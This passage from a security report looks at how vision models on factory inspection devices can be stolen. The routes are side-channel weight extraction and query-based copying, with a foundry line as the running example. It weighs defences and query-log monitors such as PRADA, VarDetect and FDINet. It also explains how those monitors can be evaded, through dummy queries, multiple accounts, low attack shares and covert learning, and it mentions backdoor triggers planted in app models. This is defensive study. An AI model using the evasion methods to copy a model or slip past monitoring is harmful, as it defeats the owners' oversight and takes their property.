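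Side channels have revealed models' architecture much more completely than their weights. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, the type of accelerator used by the conveyor-belt detector described earlier. They recorded the chip's radio emissions while it ran an unknown model, then ran many candidate versions of the first layer on the same chip to find the one whose emissions matched best. The match revealed the layer's type, size and other settings, and they repeated the process for the next layer.

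Each layer had 5,530 possible configurations and took about three hours to extract. At that rate, the smallest network tested, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242 layers, a month. Across 18 vision models, the method got an average of 99.91% of the settings right. One of its few errors was a count of 963 nodes for a layer that had 965.

The 99.91% figure doesn't measure how well a copy would work, because the method recovers no weights. Many plants also use published architectures, so an attacker could often guess much of what the method recovers. The researchers also had extensive access to the device. They removed the board's cooling fan, loaded their own models onto the chip, and assumed that an attacker could set the target's weights to zero and correctly guess some of the connections between layers. A locked device would prevent some of this.

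Some leaks can be measured without a probe. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) put a sensor circuit on the same reprogrammable chip as a small digit-recognition model. From the sensor's readings, they could tell with over 95% accuracy how much of the work ran in parallel and whether the weights had four bits or six.

The usual method for recovering weights comes from code-breaking and is called correlation power analysis. A neuron multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds the product to a running sum z:

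zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + wᵢ · xᵢ

When the chip overwrites the old sum with the new one, some of the stored bits flip, and each flip uses a little energy. Going from 5 (0101 in binary) to 6 (0110) flips two bits, while going from 5 to 7 (0111) flips only one. An attacker who knows the inputs can work out how many bits each possible weight would flip in each run. The weight whose predicted flips best match the measured energy is probably the right one. The attacker then uses it to calculate the next sum and moves on to the next weight.

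*BarraCUDA* recovered weights this way from an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for running AI on cameras and robots. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended the attack to the Jetson's Tensor Cores, circuits specialised for neural networks. Their target had only two layers. Because a convolutional filter reuses its weights across the picture, they could combine the leaks from several places and needed fewer traces. They also picked up emissions through glass, a metre from a graphics card running a language model, though they describe their work at that distance as exploratory.

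### Why a full copy is still out of reach

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) argue in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that such results provide little evidence about whether a whole model can be copied. They say that *BarraCUDA* attacked a network with random weights, that *Kraken* assumed the attacker already knew the earlier weights, and that no one had extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device.

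They tested the method's limits by simulating a perfect instrument. The simulated attacker knows the architecture and the inputs and sees the exact number of flipped bits at every step. An attack that fails under these conditions would not succeed with a better probe.

| Target network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed for a functional copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
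| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

A functional copy here means one that classifies test pictures about as accurately as the target. For comparison, the same kind of simulated attack finds the key of AES, a standard cipher, with fewer than ten traces. The attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth over $5,000, and failed in the second-to-last layer.

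VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same number of weights, so depth seems to make the difference. A classifier discards information from layer to layer, so the first layers respond differently to almost every picture while the last ones carry little more than the class. Correlation analysis can separate two candidate weights only if the numbers they multiply vary from one picture to the next. If a neuron deep in the network outputs zero for 4,990 of 5,000 pictures, only the other ten traces reveal anything about the weights it feeds. In VGG-11, the second layer took about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

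The choice of pictures matters for the same reason. Pictures from the target's own domain produced more variety in the deep layers than random noise did, which led to fewer errors. Someone attacking the foundry's model would want pictures of castings.

The other obstacle is rounding. Qaiss and colleagues studied networks that compute with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring values in this format are 1/128 apart. Suppose the running sum is 8, and the next product would be 0.100 with one candidate weight and 0.101 with another. Both new sums round to 8.1015625, so the same bits flip and even perfect measurements can't distinguish the candidates in that run. The running sum tends to grow as a neuron adds more products, and late in a long sum nearly all runs fail to distinguish a weight from its closest neighbour. In the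 eight-layer network, 150,000 noise-free traces weren't enough to recover every weight.

An attacker rarely needs to recover every weight. If two candidates for a weight nearly always give the same sum after rounding, choosing the wrong one hardly changes the output. ReLU removes some of the remaining errors by setting negative numbers to zero. Weights whose input is always zero can't be recovered, but they don't affect the output.

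This is why 5,000 traces were enough to match the small classifier's accuracy of 84%. Adversarial examples designed on that approximate copy also fooled the target about as often as ones designed with the true weights. In some copies, all the weights for one class had the wrong sign, so the copy consistently misclassified that class. The researchers could correct this with a few labelled pictures.

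A partial copy also has some value. When Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and trained the rest from scratch, they needed less training data to match the target model. This could appeal to a rival with few pictures of defects. But if the plant took its early layers unchanged from a public network, the rival could download those layers instead of extracting them from the device.

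The attack works poorly when measurements are noisy, as real ones are. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4 bit flips, a functional copy of the small classifier took about 200,000 traces. At 8 flips it took about 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 were too few. To estimate a realistic noise level, the researchers adjusted their simulation until it reproduced the success rates in *BarraCUDA*, which gave a standard deviation of 850 flips. The signal can never exceed 16 flips, because the numbers have 16 bits.

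At that level, 12.24 million traces recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0, a common image classifier, and 1.7% of those in the second. The attack fails because the traces contain too little information. Collecting them is practical for someone who owns the device, taking about 11 days if it needs 80 milliseconds per picture.

The result is less reassuring for cheap accelerators. The Edge TPU runs models with 8-bit integer weights, as did the Jetson in *Kraken*. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and integer sums usually avoid the rounding described above. Qaiss and colleagues say such models may be easier to attack, but they haven't tested this. The difficulty with depth would probably remain. The noise level is an estimate from one laboratory's equipment, and better methods could reduce the number of traces needed.

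None of these studies attacked an inspection model. It is an open question whether a PatchCore detector leaks its stored vectors when it compares an image with them.

### Matching the protection to the theft

| Protection | Theft it stops | Theft it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Copying the file from a removed drive or storage chip | Reading the model once the device has decrypted it |
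| Secure boot | Starting the device with altered software that exports the model | Abuse of approved software, side channels |
| Trusted execution | Reading by an intruder who controls the operating system | Side channels, copying of any layers kept outside the protected area |
| Binding to one chip | Running a copied file on another device | Use of the stolen device itself, reading from memory |

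How well encryption protects a model depends on where the key is stored. If the device keeps the key on the same drive as the model, a thief who takes the drive gets both. Binding the model file to the device prevents this by encrypting the file with a secret that is built into one chip and never leaves it, so other devices can't decrypt the file. This complicates repairs, because a replacement camera needs a newly encrypted file.

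With secure boot, the chip checks a digital signature before it runs any start-up software, so an attacker can't simply start the camera with their own system and read out the files. The check doesn't protect against flaws in software the manufacturer has signed, and an old version with a known flaw may still pass unless the device blocks downgrades.

Trusted execution, as in TrustZone and Intel's SGX, runs sensitive code in an isolated area of the processor that even the operating system can't read. Fitting a vision model inside is difficult because the protected memory is often small and the fast graphics processor is usually outside the isolated area. For this reason, 15 of the 44 defences that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed split the model up.

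The split can fail if the plant trained its model from a public network, because an attacker can combine that network with the exposed layers and retrain the missing ones. TEESlice, one of the 15, avoids this by leaving a public network outside and training separate private parts that always stay inside. This looks like a good match for inspection, where many models start from a public network. Another scheme, ShadowNet, disguises the weights before it sends the heavy calculations to an outside accelerator, then reverses the disguise inside the protected area. A later paper found that some disguises of this kind were not random enough to be safe.

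Only three of the 44 defences in the review addressed physical attacks. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence outside the review and gives detailed figures for its overhead. The defence uses several trained versions of each layer that produce almost the same outputs. For each picture, the device picks a version of each layer at random, so the weights keep changing and the attacker's correlations weaken. The method works on an ordinary Edge TPU without new hardware or firmware.

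Protecting a model's layers slows the device down a lot. On a version of EfficientNet, protecting just the first two layers raised the time per picture from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds, increased the file size by 4% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Across all the networks tested, inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long, and the file grew to as much as 4.3 times its original size. The foundry line has three seconds per casting, which is easily enough time for this, but a faster line might not have enough.

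The protection is also partial. The researchers tested for leakage with a t-score, which measures how clearly the traces for one fixed picture differ from those for random pictures. A score below 4.5 counts as no detectable leak. In a two-layer digit reader, the second layer's score fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's fell only from 155 to 152. The researchers attribute that small drop to leakage from the input picture. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker could reach 312 again on the second layer by using about ten times as many. A stronger setting brought most of the second layer below 4.5, but the first layer still peaked at 42.

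Most plants should first protect the model file and the device's memory, because stealing the model from either takes far less work than a side-channel attack and yields a perfect copy. Side-channel protection makes more sense for a machine builder that sells many identical devices, because a thief needs to attack only one of them successfully to get the model.

### What an operator can watch

Theft from a device leaves no query record, but it can leave other signs.

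A vision program normally reads its model file when it starts or after an update. If another program opens the file, or the vision program reads it without a restart or update, someone should investigate. The device should send its log to another machine, since an intruder with full control can erase the local copy.

Use of a debug port may also appear in the log, and a broken seal or opened housing is visible. Side-channel measurement itself is much harder to notice. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) write in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that passive attacks, which only listen, are typically stealthy, while active attacks, which disturb the chip's voltage or clock, often leave traces. But even a passive attacker may have to open the device, as the missing fan in *TPUXtract* shows.

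Operators can check for firmware changes by comparing a fingerprint of the installed software with that of the approved version. A compromised device could send a false fingerprint, so some devices sign the fingerprint with a key that the main software can't reach. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a scheme that signs one statement about the device and another about the model. This also helps against sabotage. In one attack they reviewed, researchers planted hidden triggers in the models of 54 of 116 Android apps.

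Counting the pictures a camera processes is another easy check. The foundry's controller triggers the camera 28,800 times a day, so a camera that has run its model far more often than that has probably been used for something else. The check misses an attacker who only records traces during normal production, but collecting 12.24 million traces that way would take about 14 months.

The most useful sign may be a missing device. A plant should know where every camera is, including spares and those away for repair, and ask about any that go offline for days. Once a camera has been stolen or sold, the owner can't see any of the other signs, and the first evidence may be a copy on the market. Watermarks, which a later section covers, can help the owner prove where the copy came from. Before selling or scrapping a camera, the plant should erase the model. If a camera disappears with an unprotected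 model on it, it is safest to assume that someone has copied the model.

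## Detecting copying from the query record

Substitute training takes thousands of queries, and an operator who keeps a record of them can search it for signs of copying. Since 2018, researchers have built several detectors that do this automatically and tested them on public image collections or text. Nobody seems to have tested one on pictures of industrial parts, so how well they would work on the foundry line can only be inferred.

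These detectors can monitor a cloud service, a model on the plant network, or a camera that reports to its maker, but not a privately owned camera that doesn't report back.

### What to log

| Record for each query | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Account | Comparing a customer's queries with the same customer's earlier ones |
| Device | Spotting queries that didn't come from the line's own camera |
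| Time | Spotting bursts, and queries while the line stands still |
| Image, or a fingerprint of it | Measuring how unusual the query is |
| Answer, with the score if there is one | Tracking the reject rate and running the tests that work class by class |
| Production order | Matching the query to a part that the plant really made |

A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so as a fingerprint it can show that two images are identical but not that they are similar. Most detectors need to recognise similar images, so the record must store a reduced picture or a feature vector from the network. A vector of 512 four-byte numbers takes 2 kilobytes, or 59 megabytes a day for the foundry line. Uncompressed greyscale pictures of 224 by 224 pixels would take 1.4 gigabytes a day, about half a terabyte a year.

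The log needs at least as much protection as the model file, because a thief could train a substitute on its labelled pictures. Storing vectors instead of pictures doesn't remove the risk. If the vectors are the inputs to the network's final layer and the log also contains unrounded scores, a thief could use the equation-solving attack described earlier.

### Distances between one client's queries

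In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues described what they believed was the first general method for detecting neural network extraction. The method uses the distances between one client's queries and assumes nothing about what the images show.

Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between honest queries to do much the same. Attackers at the time often made new queries by changing old ones by a fixed amount. If an attack changes each of the 784 pixels of a small digit image by a tenth of the brightness range, the new image lies 2.8 units from the old one (0.1 × √784). Hundreds of such queries produce a spike in the bell curve at that distance.

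For each query, PRADA works as follows:

1. Note the class that the target gives the image.
2. Measure the image's distance to the client's stored images of that class, and record the smallest distance.
3. Store the image as well, unless it is unusually close to one already in the store.
4. Once there are more than 100 recorded distances, drop any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and test how well the rest fit a normal distribution.
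5. Raise an alarm if the fit is too poor.

The fourth step uses the Shapiro–Wilk test:

W = ( Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎ )² / Σ ( xᵢ − x̄ )²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their mean, and aᵢ are fixed weights based on the values expected from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution well, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

Juuti and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The last four columns of the table give the number of queries each attack made before triggering the alarm.

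| Target and threshold | False alarms | Line search | Small steps | Large steps | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not tested |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA caught the line-search and small-step attacks, both from earlier papers, without a false alarm. At the threshold of 0.87, it missed the large-step attack, which Juuti and colleagues had designed. The steps in that attack happened to match the normal spacing between pictures of traffic signs.

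Raising the threshold to 0.94 solved that problem but caused PRADA to raise many false alarms in a test that the table's 0.1% leaves out. The test used 207 sequences of photographs, each showing one sign from a shrinking distance, as a car's camera would see it. Pictures were much more alike within a sequence than across sequences, so the distances between pictures didn't form a bell curve. A factory camera could cause the same problem. The Bosch station photographs each needle from 18 angles, and a line that keeps switching products sends one run of similar pictures after another. Juuti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold during a training period with only legitimate queries, which a plant could easily arrange.

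An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries so that the distances between queries follow a bell curve again. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes three to ten dummy queries for each useful one, and probably more, because they simulated the distances without producing the images. Opening several accounts is an easier way to evade PRADA, because it examines each client separately.

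PRADA also has little to work with if the attacker submits ordinary photographs without altering them. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, re-tested it on batches of 500 queries to four image classifiers. It flagged 97% to 100% of the batches from attacks that alter images step by step, but at most 39% of those from attacks that use other photographs or generated images. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 36% of honest batches too. (They also report that it caught nothing in batches of 50, but PRADA never gives a verdict before it has 100 distances, so that result means little.)

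### Comparing queries with the target's usual images

Later detectors check whether the queries resemble the images the model was built for. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) observed that all existing attacks sent images from outside the target's domain, such as photographs of cats to a classifier of dog breeds. The target tended to classify these images with low confidence and those from legitimate users with high confidence.

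*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents VarDetect, a detector built on a similar idea. A second network turns each image into a code of 32 numbers. It is trained to place the target model's training images in one region of the code space and noisy versions of them in another. Attackers' images tend to fall nearer the noisy ones, even though the network's training included no attacks.

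VarDetect keeps each user's last 100 queries and compares their codes, as a group, with those of the training images. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (average similarity within group A) + (average similarity within group B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

In an invented example, the castings have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other, and so do an attacker's photographs, but the average similarity between castings and photographs is only 0.5. Adding the two within-group averages and subtracting twice the between-group average gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6. Two groups of ordinary castings would give about zero.

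Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.5, it raised an alarm for random synthetic images, altered genuine images and unrelated ImageNet photographs. It raised none for honest users, including some who submitted images of classes missing from the target's training set, such as other traffic signs. At a stricter threshold of 0.25, those submitting missing classes triggered an alarm on two of the three datasets, and a foundry that introduces a new casting might trigger one too. The results show whether an alarm occurred but not how often, so they give no false-alarm rate.

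Blocking the user after an alarm often ruined the copy. When an attacker queried a traffic-sign classifier with ImageNet photographs, on a budget of 100,000 queries, blocking cut the copy's accuracy from 94% to 7%. Blocking did much less against an attacker who used altered versions of genuine clothing images, cutting the copy's accuracy only from 85% to 75.5%. That copy may have learned a lot from the genuine images before the alarm.

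VarDetect was also weaker against attackers who mixed their queries with ordinary ones. At the 0.25 threshold, it missed attacks on the clothing classifier when attack queries made up 5% of a user's total. At 15%, it caught every attack except the one that used ImageNet photographs against the traffic-sign classifier, which it caught at 25%. Keeping attack queries to 15% or 25% of the total means sending roughly seven or four times as many queries as the attack alone requires.

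Yao and colleagues' detector, FDINet, uses the target's own layers in place of a second network. For each class, the operator picks 20 to 100 anchors, which are training images that the target classifies with high confidence. FDINet measures the distance from a new query to each anchor of its predicted class at five layers. With 20 anchors this gives 100 distances, which a small classifier uses to label the query as ordinary or suspicious. FDINet raises an alarm if too large a share of the queries in a batch is suspicious. The operator trains the small classifier on the target's training images and outside images of a similar kind, so it needs no examples of attacks.

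Yao and colleagues tested FDINet against six attacks on classifiers of everyday objects, traffic signs, faces and skin lesions. With batches of 50 queries, it flagged 80% to 100% of attack batches, depending on the attack and dataset, and 0% to 4.1% of benign ones. With batches of 500, it again flagged 80% to 100% of attack batches and no benign ones. Each attack had 50,000 queries, which make only 100 batches of 500. If there were about as many benign queries, the true false-alarm rate for batches of 500 could still be as high as 3%.

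FDINet did worse on CIFAR-10 when the attacker's images came from CINIC-10, which partly overlaps with it. It did worse still when the attacker used a public network to adjust the images until their features resembled those of typical training images. Yao and colleagues describe the decrease as slight, but for one attack on CIFAR-10, detection fell from 80% to as little as 32%.

Foreign images should stand out more on the foundry line than they did in any of these tests, because the line's model receives pictures of one product under one lamp. A photograph of a bird is very different from those, and if the model is an anomaly detector, its score already measures the difference. An attacker who has real castings is much harder to detect, and the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier suggest that images from the target's own domain also produce the best copies.

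### Testing whole windows of traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, did not separate queries by user. They tested windows of 1,500 queries that could come from many accounts. The queries were text sent to language models, but the method doesn't require text.

An encoder turns each query into a vector. The detector computes the MMD between the window and each of 20 samples of past honest traffic, and averages the results. To set the threshold, it computes the MMD for 1,000 pairs of honest samples and takes the 95th percentile. The operator needs no examples of attacks to set the threshold.

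Liu and colleagues tried 14 combinations of attack queries and ordinary queries:

| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Larger windows make an attack much easier to detect when its queries are mixed with a lot of normal traffic. On five of the combinations, with attack queries making up 5% of the traffic, the detector flagged 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows.

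On the foundry line, the vectors would come from a vision network and each window would last 75 minutes. An intruder submitting 10,000 foreign images at 5% of the traffic would need 133 windows, or about a week, and each window could raise an alarm. If each had an independent 59% chance of doing so, the intruder would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of getting through even ten windows undetected. But 59% is an average over attacks that are easy and hard to detect, and a well-disguised attack might get through every window.

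The method fails if the reference data contains attack queries. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference data in tests by Liu and colleagues, the detector flagged 63% of attack-free windows. At 10%, it flagged 94% of attack-free windows and missed every window that contained 10% attack queries, because those windows matched the reference. A plant could avoid this by collecting reference pictures during supervised production, and again after a change of lamp, lens or product.

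A detector that works in one field may fail in another. In its original form, PRADA flagged 52% of honest text streams and 49% of attack streams, so on text it was no better than chance. Nobody knows yet which of these detectors would fail in a similar way on castings.

### False alarms on the foundry line

A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. The first two rows of this table use assumed rates, and the others apply published rates to the line's 28,800 pictures a day.

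| What the detector judges | False-alarm rate | Result on the foundry line |
|---|---|---|
| Each image | 0.1% | About 29 a day |
| Each window of 1,000 images | 1% | One every three to four days |
| Each batch of 50 (FDINet, worst result) | 4.1% | About 24 a day |
| Each block of 50 (PRADA on signs, 0.94) | 0.1% | One every two days |
| Each window of 1,500 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.3% | One every 17 days |

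The second row has a rate ten times higher than the first but produces about a hundredth as many alarms. That is still about 105 false alarms a year. If a real attack occurs once a year and sets off one alarm, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and staff will probably stop looking closely after investigating dozens of false ones.

An operator could wait for two alarms in a row before acting, which would cut false alarms to about one a year if the windows were independent. They aren't, because a dirty lens or a worn mould changes every picture until someone fixes it. These false alarms still have some use, since the quality engineers would want to know about the fault anyway.

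### Matching queries to parts

Besides counting the images its camera processes, a plant can check that every query matches a trigger, a casting and a production order, a check that most cloud providers lack. A query with no match needs an explanation even if the image looks ordinary. Calibration and maintenance also produce unmatched queries, so staff should log those under their own names.

Liu and colleagues' detector uses only the text of the queries. They note that a real deployment could also use timestamps, account details, responses and rate limits.

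Matching does not detect an intruder who replaces a production picture with another image on its way to the model, because the count stays correct. An exact hash is the right fingerprint for detecting this swap. The camera can compute one hash when it takes the picture, and the computer can compute another on arrival, before any resizing. The two hashes will differ if the picture was swapped.

Another simple test is to count the rejections in the logged answers. With the error rates assumed earlier, the foundry's model rejects about 59 of every 1,000 castings, and chance alone would rarely take that number below 37 or above 82. Foreign images, or images chosen to lie near the decision boundary, could push it well outside that range. A bad batch of metal could do the same, so the test is more useful for deciding where to look than for proving an attack.

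Production orders can also help detect the parts supplier who ships castings with flaws of graded size. Such a shipment might contain unusually many castings that score close to the threshold. Clusters of near-identical queries are a sign of a different attack, in which someone searches for images that fool the model. A later section covers that attack.

### Linking accounts

An attacker can spread queries to a cloud service over several accounts so that none of them looks unusually active. Yao and colleagues tried to link such accounts by comparing their FDINet distances. If a statistical test finds no significant difference between the distances of two suspicious accounts, FDINet treats the accounts as working together. Yao and colleagues report an accuracy of over 91% in a simulation with 100 clients, of which 2 to 20 worked together.

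That figure is hard to interpret because its formula seems to count only pairs of accounts that actually work together. If so, it doesn't measure how often the test would link two unrelated customers. The test also couldn't distinguish two different attacks that used the same images. It might also link two honest foundries that make the same casting, although FDINet should clear most honest accounts before it compares any.

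Language-model companies have met this problem on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own models on the answers. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so examining accounts one at a time would have revealed little. Anthropic relied partly on evidence outside the text of the queries, such as IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

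A cloud inspection provider could use the same kinds of evidence. But copying an image classifier takes only thousands of queries, and a foundry's camera sends 28,800 on an ordinary day, so a rival might need just one account. Inside a plant, the camera's account may be the only one, and an intruder's queries could appear under it.

### What theory says about watching queries

Canetti and Karchmer (2021) proved in *Covert Learning* that someone can learn some simple kinds of function through queries while an observer who sees every query and answer gains almost nothing. The proof relies on an assumption from cryptography. Their example is a biologist who has to run all her experiments in public but wants to be the only one who learns from them.

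The Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) assumption concerns parity functions. A parity function takes a string of bits, adds up the bits in certain secret positions, and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Anyone with enough correct answers can work out the secret positions by solving equations. If a small random share of the answers is wrong, nobody knows an efficient method for long strings. The LPN assumption is that none exists.

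Canetti and Karchmer use this to disguise queries. The learner first asks for the answers to some random inputs. She then makes a mask by adding together a secret selection of those inputs and flipping a few bits. If the assumption holds, the mask looks like random bits to anyone who doesn't know the selection. She adds the mask to her real query and submits the sum. For a parity function, the answer to a sum of two inputs is the sum of their answers, so she can subtract the mask's contribution and recover the answer to her real query, apart from occasional errors.

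Canetti and Karchmer proved that a learner can query a model so that an observer sees only what look like random examples. Their proof covers noisy parity functions and, under a stronger assumption, decision trees of moderate size. They point out that such a learner would get past the query monitors that companies use against model extraction.

A later theorem applies to any efficient monitor that examines the distribution of queries and lets honest customers work freely. If a decision tree of moderate size can compute the model and the stronger form of the LPN assumption holds, some extraction attacks will get past the monitor.

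These results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't provide an attack on the foundry's model. They concern functions of bit strings, in a setting where random strings are normal queries. On the foundry line, a random string of pixels would look like static, and a detector such as VarDetect should flag it at once. Canetti and Karchmer note that covert learning is of interest only when random examples are not enough to learn the function. For image classifiers, ordinary examples seem to be enough to make a good copy, so an attacker with plenty of them doesn't need to hide the purpose of the queries this way.

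### The licensed customer

Suppose the foundry rents its model from a machine builder and sends every picture to the builder's server. The foundry collects 45,000 labelled pictures in just over a day and a half, as many as Oliynyk and colleagues used in their largest attacks. About 450 show bad castings, which may be too few for a good copy, but the foundry can keep collecting.

Each of these queries shows a real casting, comes from the right camera at the right time, and matches a production order. No detector can find anything odd in the record, because the customer has only used the service it pays for. The copying happens later, when the customer trains a substitute model on its own computers. An intruder who reads the pictures and results as they cross the plant network also leaves no trace in the query record.

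A provider could limit the number of answers. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control over their use, gives a theorem on how low the limit must be:

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

N is the number of authorised answers, d measures the complexity of the model, and c is a constant. The owner wants to prevent a copy with an error of about ε, and δ is the chance that an attempt to learn such a copy fails. Because ε is squared, an owner who wants to prevent a copy with twice the error can allow only about a quarter as many answers.

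The theorem doesn't give a number for the foundry because nobody has worked out the constant or the complexity for an inspection model. But any query limit below 45,000 would stop the line on its second day, so a provider can hardly set one low enough to hinder copying. The provider may see no sign of copying until months later, when the customer cancels its subscription but keeps making castings.

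## Limiting what answers reveal and proving that a copy is stolen

Because a licensed customer can copy a model without doing anything suspicious, providers also try to make each answer less useful for training a substitute, or to mark the model so that they can recognise a copy later. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful as particularly difficult where accuracy matters most. Nobody seems to have tested these defences on pictures of industrial parts.

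### Shorter answers

The simplest restriction is to return only a label. In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) copied four undefended image classifiers, using 30,000 ImageNet photographs for each. Four of their attacks used the target's scores, and a fifth used only its labels.

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Copies made from scores | Copy made from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 91.6% | 82–85% | 76.6% |
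| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 71.6% | 51–53% | 40.0% |
| Bird species, 200 classes | 78.4% | 61–66% | 33.0% |
| Caltech256, 256 classes | 77.1% | 72–77% | 50.5% |

The attacks differed in other ways, so the table only roughly shows how much the scores help a copier. The gap was smallest with ten classes. A pass-or-reject model has only two classes, and its score is a single number, so withholding it may hinder a copier less than it did with birds. The label-only attacks described earlier showed that a copier with suitable images doesn't need scores.

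Rounding the scores is a milder restriction, and a copier can get around it by ignoring the scores and training on the top label alone. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *QUEEN* (2024), a copy trained this way reached 83.78% accuracy whether the target returned full scores or scores rounded to one decimal place.

Rounding works better against attacks that solve equations. The attack on logistic regression computes log(p / (1 − p)), which is infinite if the service rounds a probability of 0.97 to 1.0. Rounding also hinders exact recovery, because it relies on measuring tiny differences between outputs. But *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) notes that exact recovery has also succeeded with labels alone, so lower precision is not a general defence. TraintoDefend, which gives a network's neurons similar weights during training, was the only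 defence that researchers believed worked against exact recovery. The paper's attack broke it in November 2026 by clustering the attacker's measurements.

### Query limits

A limit on all queries that was low enough to do much against copying would also stop the production line. A limit only on pictures from outside production can slow down attackers who have to submit their own. If the foundry allowed 100 test pictures a day, an attacker would need 100 days to submit 10,000. Submitting 1,000, the number of queries that gave about 72% fidelity in one of the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier, would take ten days.

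The limit burdens the engineers, who may need to run several hundred test pictures in an afternoon to set up the station for a new casting. Someone must therefore have authority to raise it.

### Deliberately altered scores

A provider can return misleading scores and leave the top label alone. *QUEEN* compares several such methods, and the copier who used only labels again reached 83.78% against each of them. Two methods also changed some labels:

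| Defence | Accuracy of the protected model | Accuracy of the label-only copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.74% | 83.78% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 90.15% | 82.11% |
| QUEEN | 90.01% | 81.17% |

In both cases, honest users lost slightly more accuracy than the copier did.

In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues found a similarly modest effect on fidelity. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with real photographs, using both ordinary training and an improved method that starts the copy closer to the target's parameters, widens its layers and fine-tunes it at the end.

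| Defence | Accuracy lost by honest users | Fidelity, ordinary copy | Fidelity, improved copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| GRAD2 (altered scores) | 1.0 points | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 1.1 points | 79.2% | 86.0% |
| Larger weights | 1.8 points | 83.4% | 86.0% |

Under every defence, the improved copy had higher fidelity than an ordinary copy of the undefended model. The last defence, which Xiao, Hu and colleagues devised, pushes the network towards larger weights during training. It hardly affected the copies made from photographs, but it worked much better against an attack that generates its own images, where it cut the fidelity of the improved copy of a clothing classifier from 94% to 30%. An attacker with photographs of real castings would probably get past it.

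Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, alter the answers only for accounts that a detector has flagged. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to each of the model's raw scores. For a model with two labels whose raw scores differ by g, the chance that the noise flips the answer is:

chance of a flip = Φ( −g / (σ√2) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a wrong answer is about 0.2% if σ is a quarter of g, and about 8% if σ is half of g. If every casting on the foundry line had the same gap, that would mean 67 wrong answers a day in the first case and about 2,260 in the second. Real gaps vary, and answers for the castings closest to the threshold would flip most often.

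To reduce the noise, a copier can submit the same picture repeatedly and average the answers. With 25 repeats, the variance of the noise falls to one twenty-fifth, so cleaning up 10,000 answers this way takes 250,000 queries. The provider can prevent this by always using the same noise for the same picture. The copier can then average the answers to slightly altered versions of the picture, which *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calls the Smoothing Attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only recovering a single picture's scores. A substitute model learns from many pictures at once, and nobody has proved how many queries that takes under such noise.

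Giving a wrongly flagged customer worse answers has been presented as an advantage because the customer keeps its access. In inspection this could be worse than a ban, because a camera that receives noisy answers keeps running and passes bad castings, whereas a blocked camera stops the line and somebody comes to look.

### Why inspection engineers need the scores

To set a threshold, an engineer needs to see the scores of known good and bad parts. With labels only, the engineer can count errors at the current threshold but can't tell how many there would be at another. Scores also drift as a lamp ages or a mould wears, often well before the labels change. Defect maps help find the cause of a fault, such as a crack that always appears at the same corner of the mould.

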